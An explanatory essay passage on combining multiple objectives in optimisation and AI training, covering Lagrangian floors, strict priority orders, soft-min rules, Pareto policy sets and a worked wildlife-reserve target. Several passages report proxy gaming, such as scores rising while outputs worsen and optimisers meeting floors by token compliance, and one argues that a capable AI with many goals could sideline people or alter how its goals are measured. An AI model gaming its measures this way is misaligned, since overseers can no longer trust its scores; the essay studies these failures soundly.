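Software often enforces a floor with the Lagrangian method, which adds a bonus for the protected objective, raises the bonus while the objective is below its floor, and lowers it when the floor is met. This method can still favour extreme plans over a balanced one, which the floor was supposed to prevent. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives, and the aim is to maximise the first with a floor of 3 on the second. With a bonus of p for each point above the floor and an equal penalty for each point below it, the plans' totals are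 10 − 3p, 4 + p and 7p. One of the extremes beats the middle plan at every value of p. The bonus therefore hovers around 1, and the software switches between the extremes until the second objective averages 3. If a loss is irreversible, the designer has to check the floor for every plan and every year, and reject whatever fails.

In Lu and Jiang's experiments on one model, the Lagrangian method finished with an accuracy of about 44%. COVER finished with 42%, but its answers were only a quarter to a third as long. These were single runs.

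Under a strict priority order, the second objective matters only when plans tie on the first, and with fine measurements ties almost never happen. A plan that scores 10 and 0 on the two objectives would beat one that scores 9.99 and 10. The usual remedy is to require a good enough score on the first objective, then maximise the second. Bao and colleagues recommend strict orders or hard limits for concerns such as safety, legality and privacy, though they argue for the approach without testing it. Verma's gate is a softer version of a strict order. Behaviour counts only after correctness, but an answer that is 90% correct with excellent behaviour can still outscore a perfect answer with none.

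The max-min rule that CAPTAIN's developers proposed needs comparable scores and can also waste effort. If one species is doomed and will score 1 under any plan, the rule rates plans that save the other species no higher than plans that don't.

A plain minimum also gives no credit for improving anything but the worst part, which makes training jumpy. A soft version replaces it with

−(1/k) × ln(e^(−kx) + e^(−ky)),

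where x and y are the two scores and k sets how closely the result follows the minimum. For the three plans, the middle one wins whenever k is above about 0.08. Below that, the rule behaves so much like an average that the extremes win again. Lu and Jiang tested a related method, known as smooth Tchebycheff, which reduces the largest shortfall from an ideal score. It also reached about 44%, again with answers three to four times as long as COVER's, and like the Lagrangian method it lost at least 10 percentage points from its peak. Protecting the worst part does not by itself keep training stable.

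### Leaving the choice to the people affected

All these rules contain numbers that someone has to choose. One way to postpone the choice is to train a set of policies spread along the Pareto front and let each person affected pick the one that suits them best. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this without a hand-written reward. Several "teachers" with conflicting preferences compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot. In one task, one teacher prefers fast running and the other prefers slow, energy-saving movement. The software learns a separate reward model for each teacher, then trains six policies, each weighting the teachers differently.

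In four simulated tasks, this method came closer than any other to an agent trained on the teachers' true preferences. Agents trained on the average of the learned rewards, or on all the teachers' comparisons pooled together, made almost no progress. A method that gives extra weight to the worst-served teacher earned reasonable rewards on the robot-arm task but never completed it, and made no progress on the others. That method also learned its rewards differently from the others, so the extra weight may not be the cause of its poor results.

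The scoring favours sets of policies, because each teacher's result comes from whichever policy serves that teacher best. A set with one policy for each extreme would score very well without containing any compromise. The fairer comparison is with another method that also trains six policies. Adikari and colleagues compared the two by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. Measured from (0, 0), the two extreme plans alone have a hypervolume of 0, and adding (4, 4) raises it to 16. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher on one task, and the difference was within the margin of error on the other three.

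Each of LEMUR's policies still maximises a weighted sum, so the set would not include the (4, 4) plan. Adikari and colleagues report that the method also works with other formulas. Most of the teachers were short programs. In the one trial with people, the researchers acted as the teachers and made 200 comparisons each, which took less than half an hour.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, deal with larger populations by sorting people into groups. They assume that people largely agree on what a value such as safety means but disagree about how much it matters. People compare courses of action, both overall and on each value. From these comparisons, the software learns one shared reward for each value, and a set of weights and a policy for each group. A good solution ranks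 most pairs of actions as each member would, and its groups differ from one another. Adding groups improves the match but makes the groups harder to tell apart. The team tested the method in two small simulated worlds. The assumption of shared meanings may fail outside fields such as medicine, their example of near-consensus.

Neither method determines whose comparisons to collect. Bao and colleagues would include any group whose welfare, rights, official role, expertise or accountability the decision materially affects. They describe a hospital manager who asks a chatbot for a quick briefing about a possible leak of patient data by a contractor. The patients, the board, the compliance staff and the contractor all have a stake, but only the manager is in the conversation. Bao and colleagues would first apply the privacy rules, then ask for missing facts, and only then weigh the competing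 interests. In a small test with 91 invented prompts, four current models properly handled the conflict, disagreement or missing information in only 13.7% of their responses.

### Objections to a longer list

Each part of an objective is still a proxy, so adding parts gives the designer more proxies to get wrong. Verma's grounding score measured shared words, so it could reach 88% while the answers got worse, and Lu and Jiang's faithfulness score rose as the summaries lost content. Floors reduce the pressure on most parts, because the optimiser gains nothing by pushing a part beyond its floor to the point where it stops being meaningful. The part being maximised has no such limit, so it should be the one that people can measure best.

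Anything left off the list is also still at risk. In the four-group reserve, a reward that covered only the birds ended at a utility of −1.88. If it covered amphibians as well, the planner would still sacrifice the butterflies and end at about 0.60, below the starting value of 2.20. Nobody can list everything, so a designer also needs to limit what the optimiser can change and check its results against something outside the reward.

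Floors also encourage token compliance. When every species in the three-species chain had to make up at least 5% of the animals, the optimiser held the middle one at exactly 5%. A manager could meet a floor on animal numbers by releasing captive-bred animals before each survey. A floor on the number of breeding pairs over several years is harder to meet this way, and people can inspect any quantity that is just above its minimum. But these measures cost money and don't remove the incentive.

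The hardest objection to giving an AI several goals comes from people who worry about very capable AI. They argue that if only one of its many goals involves people, the AI could leave people with a tiny share of what matters. If that goal were slightly wrong, pursuing it hard could still produce a terrible world, so having several goals might not make a system any safer. Others reply that getting part of an agent's motivation right must be easier than getting all of it right, and that an agent with more goals is more likely to have at least one that is sound.

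Much of this disagreement depends on how the goals combine. In a weighted sum, the other parts can outweigh one good part among a thousand. If each part has a floor, meaning a minimum score every plan must meet, one good part can rule out a plan by itself. That part can be imperfect, because a rough measure of whether people are alive and free would be enough to rule out the worst outcomes. However, a bad part can also rule out a good plan. A floor also works only if the system can't change how the part is measured, which no formula guarantees.

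### Rewriting the reserve's target

The five-species reserve can now have a better target than a Hill number. Take the larger version, with 500, 300, 150, 40 and 10 animals, and suppose the two most common species belong to the same genus. A plan is acceptable only if it meets these conditions in every year:

- the two most common species keep at least 400 and 250 animals, which leaves room for ordinary bad years
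- the other three keep at least today's 150, 40 and 10
- the five species together number at least 1,000.

The total matters because the species floors add up to only 850, so without it all the common species could fall to their floors at once. Among the acceptable plans, the manager chooses the one with the highest Leinster–Cobbold index at q = 2, counting only the five original species. The index uses a similarity of 0.8 for the two species in the same genus and 0 for every other pair.

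| Change | Index | Floors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | Met |
| Commonest species culled to 300, rarest lost | 1.79 | Three broken |
| Every species halved | 1.66 | All broken |
| Alien replaces the third species | 1.24 | Two broken |
| Every species halved, 9,500 of one alien arrive | 1.66 | All broken |
| Habitat work: 500, 300, 170, 60 and 30 animals | 1.83 | Met |
| The same, after shooting 60 of the commonest species | 1.89 | Met |

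The floors rule out the changes that the earlier indices wrongly scored as improvements, including the cull, which still raises the index. They also prevent the highest-scoring state from leaving out a species that resembles others.

The last row shows that the new target still rewards killing. Habitat work brings the total to 1,060, so the optimiser can raise the index by shooting 60 common animals without breaking any floor. Raising the floor for the most common species to 500 would prevent this, but one cold winter could then put every plan below a floor. The simplest solution is to remove shooting from the permitted actions, as in CAPTAIN, which could only protect land.

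A cold winter could still push the fourth species down to 35, and then no plan would be acceptable. The rule needs a fallback for that case, such as a max-min rule, which chooses the plan whose largest proportional shortfall is smallest.

The target leaves out insects, plants and the people who use the land. It counts animals rather than breeding pairs, so ten old birds meet the floor for the rarest species just as ten young ones do. The similarity of 0.8 and the floors are judgements. The floor of 10 is only the current count, and an ecologist might reasonably say that a population of ten is already too small to last.
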